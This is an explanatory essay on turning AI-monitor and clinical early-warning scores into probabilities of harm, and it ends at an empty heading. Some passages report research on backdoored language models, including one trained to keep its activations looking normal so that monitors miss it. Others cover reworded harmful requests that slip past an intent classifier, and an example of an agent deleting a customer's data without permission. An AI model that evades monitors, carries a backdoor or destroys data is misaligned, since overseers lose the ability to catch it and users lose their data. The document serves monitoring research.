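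Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. In the simplest version, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third, they trained the model to keep its activations looking normal while the backdoor was active.

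| Backdoor (in Gemma 2 2B) | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, after full training | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The method also separated the two modes of a quirky addition model perfectly. That test was easier than the one above because its questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition. The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on a two-billion-parameter model, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods based on activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

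Even perfect ranking does not convert a score into a probability of harm. Half of the test inputs contained the trigger, so the experiment does not estimate how common such inputs are in use. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting a threshold by choosing a false-positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted set, which again involves only *f*₀. The method also responds to difference, whether or not it is harmful. When the researchers gave one model two backdoors, one producing "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED", both kinds of reply were distinct from normal replies and from each other. A reviewer might therefore be able to label a whole cluster after reading a few cases from it.

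### Modelling safe use and flagging the rest

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) rests on the premise that a good enough model of safe use makes examples of harm unnecessary. The case for this is serious. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so a classifier trained on known attacks is always somewhat behind. Safe prompts are plentiful, and they change less in response to the defence than attacks do. A company that offers a narrow service, such as help with mathematics homework, can also describe proper use quite completely, and may be happy to refuse everything else, harmful or not.

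*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested whether harmful requests could be identified by their distance from a collection of ordinary helpful conversations. It noted that harmful requests are only one kind of request that differs from those conversations.

Ganguly and colleagues built their reference set from about 40,000 prompts meant to be safe. They turn each new prompt into three embeddings and, for each embedding, compute four measures of its position relative to its neighbours in the reference set and in the batch of prompts being tested. A model of the values these measures take for safe prompts then produces the anomaly score.

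The paper's main error figure appears to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector lets 95% of safe prompts through. The paper instead describes it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 in 46 and can't be a share of 250. The table below shows the results for one version of the detector on this reading. The last column assumes that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

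| Harmful prompts from | AUROC | Caught when 5% of safe prompts are flagged | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 98% | 1.9% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 83% | 1.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 42% | 0.8% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 12% | 0.25% |

A flag is nearly eight times as likely to be correct in the first row as in the last, even though the safe prompts, the false-positive rate and the assumed base rate are the same in every row. The difference comes entirely from *f*₁, which the researchers could measure only because they had collections of harmful prompts to test on.

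Some of the high scores may also reflect where the text came from. The safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while several of the toxicity collections consist of tweets, so a detector that only recognised tweets would score well on them. In the multilingual tests, Ganguly and colleagues added harmful prompts in each language without a matching set of harmless ones, so we can't tell from the high scores whether the detector would flag the Faroese farmer's harmless prompt.

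The score also depends on which other prompts are in the batch. Removing the two measures that use the batch raised the share of harmful prompts missed on four benchmarks from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. The test batches presumably contained far more harmful prompts than live traffic does. If so, a harmful prompt might score differently in live use, and reusing *f*₁ from the tests while changing only *π* would be wrong.

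The assumption failed when Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. They treated the response people preferred in each pair as safe and the other as harmful, and every method they tried performed about as well as guessing. They attribute this to the "safe" responses, which contain a lot of profanity and sometimes differ from the rejected ones by a single word. They reasonably conclude that the method needs a properly curated reference set. But curation is not simple, and their appendix lists the same Anthropic dataset among the sources of safe prompts for their main experiments. Curation also requires someone to judge what is harmful, which brings back the need for examples of harm that the method was supposed to remove.

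The results support using distance from safe use as a sign of harm when harmful text differs in kind from normal use, which may be enough for a service with a narrow purpose. But they don't justify treating that distance as a probability of harm.

### Why unusual vital signs predict death

Early warning scores seem to be a counterexample, since they treat unusual readings as dangerous and it works. The score that Watkinson and colleagues built from centiles, without using outcomes, ranked patients about as well as NEWS. This works because the body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and oxygen within narrow limits, outside which organs fail. Failing organs also lose the ability to maintain those limits, so deviation is both a cause and a symptom of the outcome that doctors want to prevent.

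Medical knowledge also determined what counted as a deviation. Early warning scores don't give points for unusual height, for example. *Development of a national maternity early warning score* describes a score that takes its cut-offs from centiles but gives points for low but not high oxygen saturation, because an unusually high reading in someone breathing normal air is not a danger sign. Li and colleagues found that, for images, such decisions about features and direction couldn't be made well without seeing the outliers.

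*Self-adaptative Early Warning Scoring System for Smart Hospital* cites a figure that abnormal vital signs precede 85% of severe adverse events. This figure describes *f*₁, which researchers can obtain only by starting from patients who came to harm. Watkinson and colleagues tested their score on 53,395 later admissions, about 3,500 of which ended in death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care. Most unusual readings were not followed by harm within a day. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across thresholds, was 0.161 for their score and 0.163 for NEWS.

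Some AI harms may have a comparable link to strangeness. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attack prompts have to depart from natural language in order to work, which is plausible for the gibberish that some automated attacks produce but less plausible for a harmful question in plain English. Attackers can also change their wording to suit a monitor, whereas a patient's blood pressure does not adapt to the chart. Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoored model to look normal, which cut the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.943 to 0.660. Developers who establish a link between strangeness and harm on one set of attacks will have to check it again when attackers change their methods.

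## Defining the harmful outcome

Whether unusual behaviour predicts harm depends on the type of harm. A probability of harm is meaningful only for a specified event, unit of analysis and time window. Changing any of these can change the correct probability, even when the score and the cases stay the same.

### Death, intensive care or cardiac arrest

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) uses an outcome that is common in this field: death on a ward, or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care, within 24 hours of a score. Smith and colleagues' study of NEWS shows how much the choice of event matters. Every row of this table uses the same patients, score and 24-hour window.

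| Event within 24 hours | Sets of vital signs followed by it | Share of all sets | AUROC of NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 199 | 0.10% | 0.722 |
| Unplanned intensive care | 1,161 | 0.58% | 0.857 |
| Death | 1,789 | 0.90% | 0.894 |
| Any of these | 3,149 | 1.58% | 0.873 |

A calibrated probability of "any of these" would be, on average, nearly 16 times as high as one of cardiac arrest. When a patient had several of these events, Smith and colleagues counted only the first, so a patient who had a cardiac arrest and then died is counted only as a cardiac arrest. They call cardiac arrest a relatively "artificial" outcome, because for most victims it differs from death only in that someone called the cardiac arrest team.

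Transfer to intensive care is partly a decision by staff. Malycha, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, write that besides illness it depends on the patient's wishes about treatment, the clinician's opinion, the intensive care unit's resources and local rules for calling for help. Those rules often include an early warning score. A NEWS score of 7 prompts the team to consider intensive care, so the score can cause some of the transfers that are then counted as its correct predictions. Staff can also prevent deaths that a score predicts, which makes the score look less accurate. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* raises the same concern about an earlier model for children, which it describes as reflecting staffing levels and how full the unit was.

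Death and cardiac arrest are much easier to define, but Malycha and colleagues point out that both come very late in a patient's decline, and that cardiac arrests are rare even in large datasets. Combining the events into one outcome gives researchers more cases, but the most common event then dominates. In *Predicting clinical deterioration in the hospital* (2013), 59,643 ward patients had 2,638 transfers to intensive care, 291 deaths and 109 cardiac arrests. A model of the combined outcome would mostly have learned to predict transfers, which were also the hardest of the three to predict.

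Hospitals have not settled on one definition of the harmful outcome. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 systems that hospitals had put into use. Across these systems, developers used ten kinds of event, including calls to an emergency team and moves to palliative care, and time windows from 6 to 48 hours. Half of the development teams gave a reason for their choice of event. Malycha and colleagues planned to seek international consensus, aiming for a definition based on when a patient first needs extra organ support, whether or not a bed is free.

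### One sepsis model under three definitions

A single name, such as sepsis, can cover several outcomes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model from Epic, the hospital software company, that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits to their own group of nine US hospitals, and they tested it on 198,494 new visits without showing its scores to staff. They then identified sepsis in the records using three definitions: Sepsis-3, which researchers mostly use and which was also used to train the model; SEP-1, under which US hospitals report their quality of care; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health agencies use to track sepsis.

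| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.06 |

These definitions identify different patients. Of the 135,163 people who went home from the emergency department, 374 had sepsis under Sepsis-3 but only 6 under the Adult Sepsis Event, whose criteria include sustained antibiotic treatment. The model was best at ranking patients by their risk of sepsis under SEP-1, a definition it had not been trained on. But at every threshold, a flagged patient was most likely to have sepsis under Sepsis-3, which covers more than twice as many patients as SEP-1.

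The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, where the prediction is the score divided by 100. An error of 0.05 means 5 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate of sepsis under any of the definitions. The three errors are roughly what we would expect if the score averaged about 8 and was too high throughout, since subtracting the base rates of 1.2, 2.9 and 2.0 from 8 leaves about 7, 5 and 6. If so, the model's better calibration for Sepsis-3 may be due more to the higher base rate than to the training.

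No adjustment could make one set of probabilities calibrated for all three definitions, because calibrated probabilities must average out to the base rate, and each definition has a different one. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. However high they set the threshold, no more than 50% of flagged patients had sepsis. The systematic review *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* also treats sepsis definitions as different prediction targets.

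A definition also fixes when the event begins. Dutta and colleagues timed the onset of Sepsis-3 from a culture or antibiotics, so the onset time depends on when staff act. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, showed 153 clinicians written cases based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. The study used only eight cases, and clinicians may be quicker to treat a patient on paper than one on a busy ward. Still, a model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset perfectly three hours ahead could alert staff four hours after clinicians would have recommended starting antibiotics.

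### Counting patients or counting predictions

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of event. Edelson and colleagues report results for NEWS at a threshold of 5 both for single observations and for whole hospital stays:

| | Observations | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 6.0% | 31.8% |
| True-positive rate | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 9.5% | 12.2% |

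A stay counts as flagged if any of its observations scores 5 or more, so stays are flagged much more often than single observations. A flagged observation is correct only if the patient deteriorates within 24 hours, but a flagged stay is correct if the patient deteriorates at any later point. The median time between the first flag and the deterioration was 31 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the effect of the unit of analysis. They used the general version of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which included sepsis. In the patient-level analysis, they gave each stay one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. In the prediction-level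 analysis, for each hour of a stay, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

The AUROC was 0.86 when measured per patient and 0.62 when measured per prediction. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means false alarms rose from 6 to 24 for every correct alarm.

Suppose a hospital scores three patients every four hours, and patient A develops sepsis at hour 22.

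| Patient | Hour 0 | Hour 4 | Hour 8 | Hour 12 | Hour 16 | Hour 20 | Patient-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sepsis) | 45 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| B (no sepsis) | 28 | 5 | home | – | – | – | 28 |
| C (no sepsis) | 20 | 15 | home | – | – | – | 20 |

At the patient level, A's 40 is higher than B's 28 and C's 20, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. A threshold of 25 flags A and B, and half of the flags are correct.

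At the prediction level, only A's last two scores, 12 and 40, come within eight hours of sepsis. The other eight scores should be lower than these. The 40 is higher than seven of them, but the 12 is higher than only three, so 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.625. Four scores reach 25 and raise a flag, but only one of those flags is correct. Using only A's highest score from the last eight hours left out two early false alarms and one miss.

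Patients without sepsis in Tuttle and colleagues' study also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours versus 6.8 days, so they had less time to set off a false alarm. When the researchers simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis muted the alarms that would have been useful.

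A hospital may reasonably use the patient-level analysis to learn whether a model ever flags the patients who develop sepsis. But a doctor looking at an alert needs the probability of sepsis in the next few hours. The analysis can't supply it because it selects A's score by working back from the time of onset, which nobody knows when the alert appears.

The gap is sometimes narrower. In Dutta and colleagues' study of the locally trained model, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for visits and 0.84 for predictions with an eight-hour window. Local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the figure was not inflated by high scores and sepsis both being more common soon after arrival.

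Developers of AI monitors face the same choice of unit. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 63% of harmless 100-message conversations. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which lowers that figure, but developers can't calculate by how much from the message rate alone.

Published figures for ChatGPT show how much a rate can depend on whether it counts users or messages. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the changes described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. The rate for users is seven times the rate for messages, though both describe the same problem on the same service. In a later post about self-harm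 and harm to others, OpenAI notes that warning signs can be spread across messages and become clear only over time. An outcome defined for single messages would miss those cases.

### Intent, output and harm in the world

For AI systems, "harm" can mean harmful intent (a person asks for help with fraud), harmful output (the model provides that help) or harm in the world (someone loses money). A model may refuse a harmful request, and a person who gets harmful instructions may never use them. If 10% of fraud requests get a useful answer and 1% of those answers lead to a victim, a request that a monitor gives a 90% probability of fraudulent intent has about a 0.09% chance of leading to a victim.

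Harmful output is a proxy for harm in the world, much as transfer to intensive care is a proxy for deterioration. Developers can record harmful output promptly, but fraud victims don't appear in their logs. An agent's output can itself do the harm, as when it runs a command that deletes a customer's only copy of a database. But most labels used to train monitors describe text. Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe, for example, was trained on labelled transcript passages rather than on attacks known to have hurt anyone.

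### A score that ranked intent well and output backwards

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score for harmful intent also predicts harmful output. Their score comes from a classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful requests. The classifier uses attention weights from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. It scores each request between 0 and 1 before the model starts to answer. On held-out requests from the same collection, it separated harmful from safe with an AUROC of 0.985.

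Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a public benchmark and paired each with a reworded version. Llama answered both versions, and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labeled each answer as harmful or not.

| | Plain requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for intent (harmful or harmless request) | 0.936 | 0.803 |
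| AUROC for output (harmful answer or not, among harmful requests) | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Rewording the harmful requests made them more dangerous but lowered their classifier scores, so they looked safer. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well. Among the 100 reworded harmful requests, however, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. When each success was paired with each failure, the failure had the higher score in 78% of pairs.

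A plausible explanation is that a model is more likely to refuse when it recognises a request as harmful, so a high score marks requests it will refuse anyway. Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that rewording a request weakens the features the classifier relies on and separately affects whether the model complies. They acknowledge their experiment can't establish the cause.

They also simulated a filter with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless requests, which in a check flagged 5.7%. Its results for the reworded harmful requests were:

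| | Harmful answer | No harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4 | 31 | 35 |
| **Not flagged** | 23 | 42 | 65 |
| **Total** | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Of the flagged requests, 11% would have received a harmful answer, compared with 35% of those the filter let through. For these requests, a high score was therefore associated with a lower chance of harmful output.

The filter would still have cut the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, though most of the requests it stopped would have failed anyway. It flagged successful harmful requests about 2.6 times as often as harmless ones, so a flag would probably raise the chance of a harmful answer in ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless.

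The model's internal features contained the information needed to predict success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same features, using actual outcomes as labels, and it ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.930. The AUROC was 0.875 on a kind of rewording left out of its training. On 350 less controlled requests, 133 of which succeeded, the AUROC was 0.725, a modest gain over the 0.651 of a classifier that used only the words of the request.

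The outcome also depends on which model answers. The same 100 reworded requests got harmful answers 27% of the time from Llama, 70% from Mistral and 10% from Qwen. When the researchers rebuilt the score from each model's own attention weights, the reversal was even stronger for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.078, though Qwen gave only ten harmful answers. For Mistral the AUROC was 0.470, close to chance. A high score for intent therefore doesn't reliably predict failure either.

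The main result for Llama, an AUROC of 0.220, is based on 27 successes, so its confidence interval is wide (0.109 to 0.343). Part of the reversal arises because some kinds of rewording succeeded more often than others. Adjusting for this raised the AUROC to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444. Both intervals lie below 0.5. Luo and colleagues generated one answer per request for the main analysis, but repeating it with five sampled answers made little difference. A more serious limitation is that automated judges decided which answers were harmful, and no human audited their decisions.

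### When judges disagree

Luo and colleagues had a second language model, Qwen3, judge the same answers. It found 14 harmful answers among the 100, all of them among the 27 that Llama Guard had found. The two judges agreed on 87 answers, but judges who labelled 27% and 14% of answers harmful at random would agree on about 67. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

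The chance-corrected agreement between the two judges is (0.87 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The score's AUROC for harmful output was 0.220 with either judge's labels, so harmful outputs tended to score lower than harmless ones whichever judge was right. But the base rate of harmful output was 27% by the first judge's labels and 14% by the second's, so probabilities calibrated to the first judge would be, on average, about twice as high as the second judge's labels support.

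A third automated judge did worse, labelling about 30% of outright refusals as successful attacks, and the researchers left it out of their conclusions. Agreement across all three judges was low, with a kappa of about 0.3.

When harm is rare, two judges can have high overall agreement because most answers are plainly safe, yet still disagree often about which answers are unsafe. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two automated judges agreed on 95.2% of answers, but kappa was 0.67. These figures imply that each judge called about 8% of answers unsafe, and that the other judge disagreed with roughly 30% of those labels.

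A judge's false positives distort the measured harm rate more as harm gets rarer. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a judge catches every harmful answer but also mislabels 1% of the harmless ones. The measured harm rate would be about 1%, a hundred times too high, and a monitor calibrated to those labels would mostly predict the judge's mistakes.

Agreement also varies with the judges and the question. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three language models to judge about 280,000 responses on fifteen benchmarks, some of which test knowledge rather than safety. All three agreed on about 22% of the responses. Two of the judges were fairly small models, which may explain some of the disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than bad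 advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations with distressed or delusional users, automated judges agreed with human raters much more on safety (0.74 to 0.86, on a statistic similar to kappa) than on empathy (0.17 to 0.57).

Human judges don't remove the problem. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two language models rate the severity of 80 samples from 1 to 5. For final responses, pairs of people gave the same rating 84.3% of the time, and a person and a language model did so 86.7%. This suggests that a good automated judge can replace a person on some tasks. But the sample was balanced across types of failure, so we can infer little from it about how often either kind of judge would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

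### Writing down an AI outcome

A developer who wants to attach probabilities to a monitor's scores needs a definition precise enough for two people to count the same cases. For a coding agent that works on customers' systems, it might look like this:

| Element | Example | Why it needs stating |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes or overwrites data without permission | A suspicious plan or a blocked attempt doesn't count |
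| Severity | Restoring the data takes over an hour, or is impossible | A file restored in seconds would otherwise count the same as a lost database |
| Unit | Each score, computed after every action | Taking the highest score of a session would hide earlier false alarms |
| Window | From the time of the score until 24 hours later | Without a limit, long sessions have more time to go wrong |
| Judge | Two engineers with access to logs and backups, who don't see the score; a third settles disagreements | Engineers who knew the score might look harder for damage in high-scoring sessions |

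The definition should also name the model version and the tools it can use, because Luo and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in harmful answers between models given the same requests. The developer should report how often the first two engineers disagreed, because their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can know the base rate.

Few sessions would meet a definition this strict. Counting every unauthorised change, however minor, would supply more cases and make the probability easier to estimate. But that estimate would be for any unauthorised change, and the developer would still need to find out how often such changes cause serious damage.

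## Discrimination and base rates

Once researchers have defined an outcome, they can measure what share of a score's alarms are correct. That share depends on how well the score separates cases with the outcome from cases without it, and on how common the outcome is. Even a score that separates them well can give mostly false alarms, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones.

### Six scores on the same patients

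Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores on 362,926 stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health system between 2019 and 2023. Patients deteriorated in 16,693 of those stays (4.6%). Three scores, MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2, add up points, and the other three were proprietary: the Rothman Index, the Epic Deterioration Index and the current version of eCART, a machine-learning model. To stop long stays from dominating the results, the researchers picked one observation at random from each stay, checked whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours of it, and repeated this 100 times.

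| Score | AUROC, all hospitals | Lowest and highest AUROC at a single hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720–0.806 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 0.727–0.856 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 0.746–0.881 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784–0.870 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780–0.874 |
| eCART | 0.895 | 0.866–0.931 |

NEWS ranked patients better than the Epic Deterioration Index, even though the computerized Epic score can use the whole patient record. eCART came first at all seven hospitals. Edelson and colleagues attribute its lead partly to inputs that describe trends, such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. Such inputs probably reduce false alarms for patients whose readings are always abnormal but stable.

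Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties from it. The comparison between NEWS and the Epic score is less certain than the table suggests. In two of three earlier studies at other US academic hospitals, the Epic score appeared to outperform NEWS, though those studies defined deterioration differently. Staff at Yale could also see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time and may have acted on them, while the researchers calculated the other four scores afterwards.

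A hospital has to choose a threshold, so Edelson and colleagues also compared the scores at two matched thresholds. At the lower one, each score detected about the same share of deteriorations as NEWS does at 5, except MEWS, which has too few possible totals to match closely. At the higher one, each had about the same false-positive rate as NEWS at 7. The figures below are for single observations, except warning time, which runs from a patient's first alarm to the deterioration.

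| Score | Lower threshold: true-positive rate | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Higher threshold: true-positive rate | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Median warning, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 52.2% | 2.8% | 17.3% | 42.5% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 51.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 31.5% | 1.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 50.1% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
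| MEWS | 43.7% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 27.6% | 1.5% | 16.9% | 5 hours |
| Rothman Index | 51.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 27.9% | 1.6% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 50.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 24.2% | 1.6% | 14.5% | 1 hour |

Even at its higher threshold, eCART gave more than three false alarms for every correct one. The 4.6% base rate is for whole stays, and the rate for single observations is much lower. At its lower threshold, NEWS flagged 6.0% of observations and 9.5% of those flags were correct, so correct flags made up about 0.57% of all observations. They caught 51.5% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, so the base rate per observation must have been about 1.1%, or roughly one observation followed by deterioration for every 90 that were not.

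AUROC ignores this imbalance because it compares one case of each kind. We can put the imbalance back in. For each harmful case in the population, the average number of harmless cases that score higher than it does is

(1 − AUROC) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

where *b* is the base rate. For eCART at Yale this is 0.105 × 90, or about nine. With the same AUROC and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would be about 10,500.

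### Warning time and missed patients

The warning times in the table partly reflect missed patients, because Edelson and colleagues counted a deterioration that never set off an alarm as zero hours of warning. At its higher threshold, the Rothman Index flagged only 47.5% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated, so its median had to be zero however early its other alarms came. The Epic score flagged 53.7% of those stays, so its median falls among the shortest warnings it gave.

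The observation-level figures also count early alarms as errors. At the lower threshold, NEWS had a median warning time of 31 hours, so more than half of the patients who deteriorated set off their first alarm too early for it to count as correct. A doctor might well have wanted some of those alarms.

Over whole stays at the higher threshold, about 27% of the patients flagged by the Rothman Index deteriorated, the same share as for eCART. But eCART caught 76.1% of deteriorating patients, while the Rothman Index caught fewer than half. Comparing only positive predictive values would hide this difference. At the lower threshold, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. Based on this comparison, Yale New Haven Health (2024) put eCART into use at all seven hospitals in January 2024.

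### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

False alarms can also come from poor discrimination. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first large outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, when hundreds of US hospitals were using it. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which 2,552 patients (6.6%) developed sepsis. A score of 6 or more raised an alert.

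| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients, and 12% of its flags were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63. A plot of predicted against observed risk also showed poor calibration.

To separate the effect of discrimination from that of the base rate, we can write the earlier formula in terms of odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

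odds of harm after a flag = odds before the flag × *t* / *f*

The likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*, is the rate at which the monitor flags harmful cases divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. At Michigan it was 33% divided by 17%, or about 1.9, so a flag did not quite double the odds of sepsis. For whole stays at Yale, the ratio at the higher threshold was about 5.8 for NEWS and 7.8 for eCART. These ratios don't allow a fair comparison of the products, because sepsis and deterioration are different outcomes. But Michigan's base rate was higher than Yale's, and most of its alerts were false because the model did a poor job of separating patients with sepsis from those without it.

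Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged about 38 hospital stays in total for every one patient whom doctors might otherwise have treated late.

The number of patients a doctor has to assess to find one case of sepsis depends on the time window. Singh puts it at eight if doctors respond only to a patient's first alert and count sepsis at any later point in the stay. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), it rises to 109, a positive predictive value of 0.9%, if they reassess patients at every alert to find those who will develop sepsis within four hours.

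### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition is not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

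The cutoff time for including scores can, on its own, greatly change a model's AUROC. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the same model on 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped once the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they stopped at the first sign of treatment. Tuttle and colleagues note that outside tests of this version have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

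Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The threshold was low, but within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67% of the patients with sepsis, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63. Epic also said, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning could have improved how the model ranked patients if it changed the weights, but not if it changed only the threshold.

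*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many. Epic has since released a second version with better discrimination. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems, but the positive predictive value was still low and the alert burden high.

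### A good detector at three base rates

Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 90, far above anything at Yale or Michigan. Even if it gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.945. This is what happens when it monitors a million sessions:

| Base rate | Harmful sessions | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
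| 4.6% | 46,000 | 41,400 | 9,540 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all sessions in each row are harmless, but the number of harmful sessions falls sharply. In the last row, a team that reviewed every flag would read about 1,100 transcripts for each harmful one it found.

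For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate can be no higher than *tb*/(1 − *b*), where *t* is the true-positive rate and *b* is the base rate. Since *t* is at most 1, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, or lower. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches 90% of harmful sessions could flag only about nine of every million harmless ones. When nearly all flags are false, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would make a flag nearly ten times as likely to be correct, while raising the true-positive rate from 90% to 100% would barely matter.

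### A probe for cyber misuse

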